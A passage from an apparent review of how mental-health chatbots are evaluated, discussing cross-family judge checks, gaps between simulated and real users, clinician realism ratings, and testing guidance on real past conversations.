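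Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated part of their test with OpenAI's GPT-5 as both the simulated user and the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9 for concerning behaviour, on a scale where 1 means none, up from 1.02 when Anthropic models filled both roles. The team argues that this rules out favouritism by the Anthropic models, because GPT-5, the next-best chatbot, had scored 3.02. But that score came from the first test, so the comparison mixes two sets of simulated users and judges. A stronger check would test every chatbot with both sets.

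Using a second model family will not remove errors that most language models share. The best remedy for those errors is a set of conversations for which clinicians have decided in advance what the reply must address. The judge then only has to check whether the reply asks about the books, rather than recognize that the books matter.

### How well simulated users predict people

Comparisons between simulated and real users were still rare in 2025, according to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025). Those published since mostly concern search and customer service, and they show large differences. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated searchers wrote 37.5 words per message and real ones wrote 12.8. Instructions to be brief changed the message length, but a classifier could still easily distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones.

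Simulated users also tend to make a system look better. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded with 63.6% of real people and with up to 77.8% of simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information at the start, put up with mistakes and never became truly frustrated.

Mental health simulators have similar faults. *PSI-Bench* (2026) tested seven language models as patients with depression. Their replies were too long, varied too little from patient to patient, and became positive too quickly. If a simulated patient recovers whatever the chatbot says, every test condition looks good and any benefit from guidance is harder to detect.

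Early versions of VERA-MH's simulated users wrote several paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues then told them to leave if they no longer expected anything useful, and many now end conversations in apparent frustration. This is more realistic, but reticence may be the hardest trait to simulate. When clinicians checked the earlier version, the level of openness they perceived matched the instructions in only 36.5% of ratings, and choosing randomly among the three possible levels would match about a third of the time. The suicide risk they perceived matched in 71.6% of ratings, and when it didn't, the user nearly always seemed less at risk than intended.

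This fault could bias a test of guidance in either direction. If users who are supposed to hide their distress state it openly, the analysers will look better than they are. But the dialogue model can also recognise openly stated distress without help, so the test could underestimate the benefit of the guidance.

Clinicians' ratings of realism are mixed and don't resolve the question. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, clinicians gave the simulated exchanges an average of 4.15 out of 5, while those in Bentley and colleagues' study gave the users' way of communicating 2.89. One possible reason for the difference is that the first group judged single exchanges and the second read whole conversations, in which users tended to repeat themselves. Belli and colleagues add that clinicians may know therapy transcripts better than they know how people talk to chatbots.

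Vowels and colleagues found that the language of their simulated patients overlapped substantially with that of real users in 50 voice conversations with a mental health chatbot. But the earlier studies that supplied those conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison covers only the no-risk patients. It also measured only similarity of wording and didn't test whether real users and simulated patients react the same way to a bad reply.

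A developer can rely less on simulated conversations by using real past ones, with the users' consent, and generating replies to the same message with and without guidance. Clinicians can then compare the replies without knowing which ones were guided, and no user has to receive an untested reply. This method preserves the way real people hint at a danger or hide it, but it can't show how they would have responded to the new replies.
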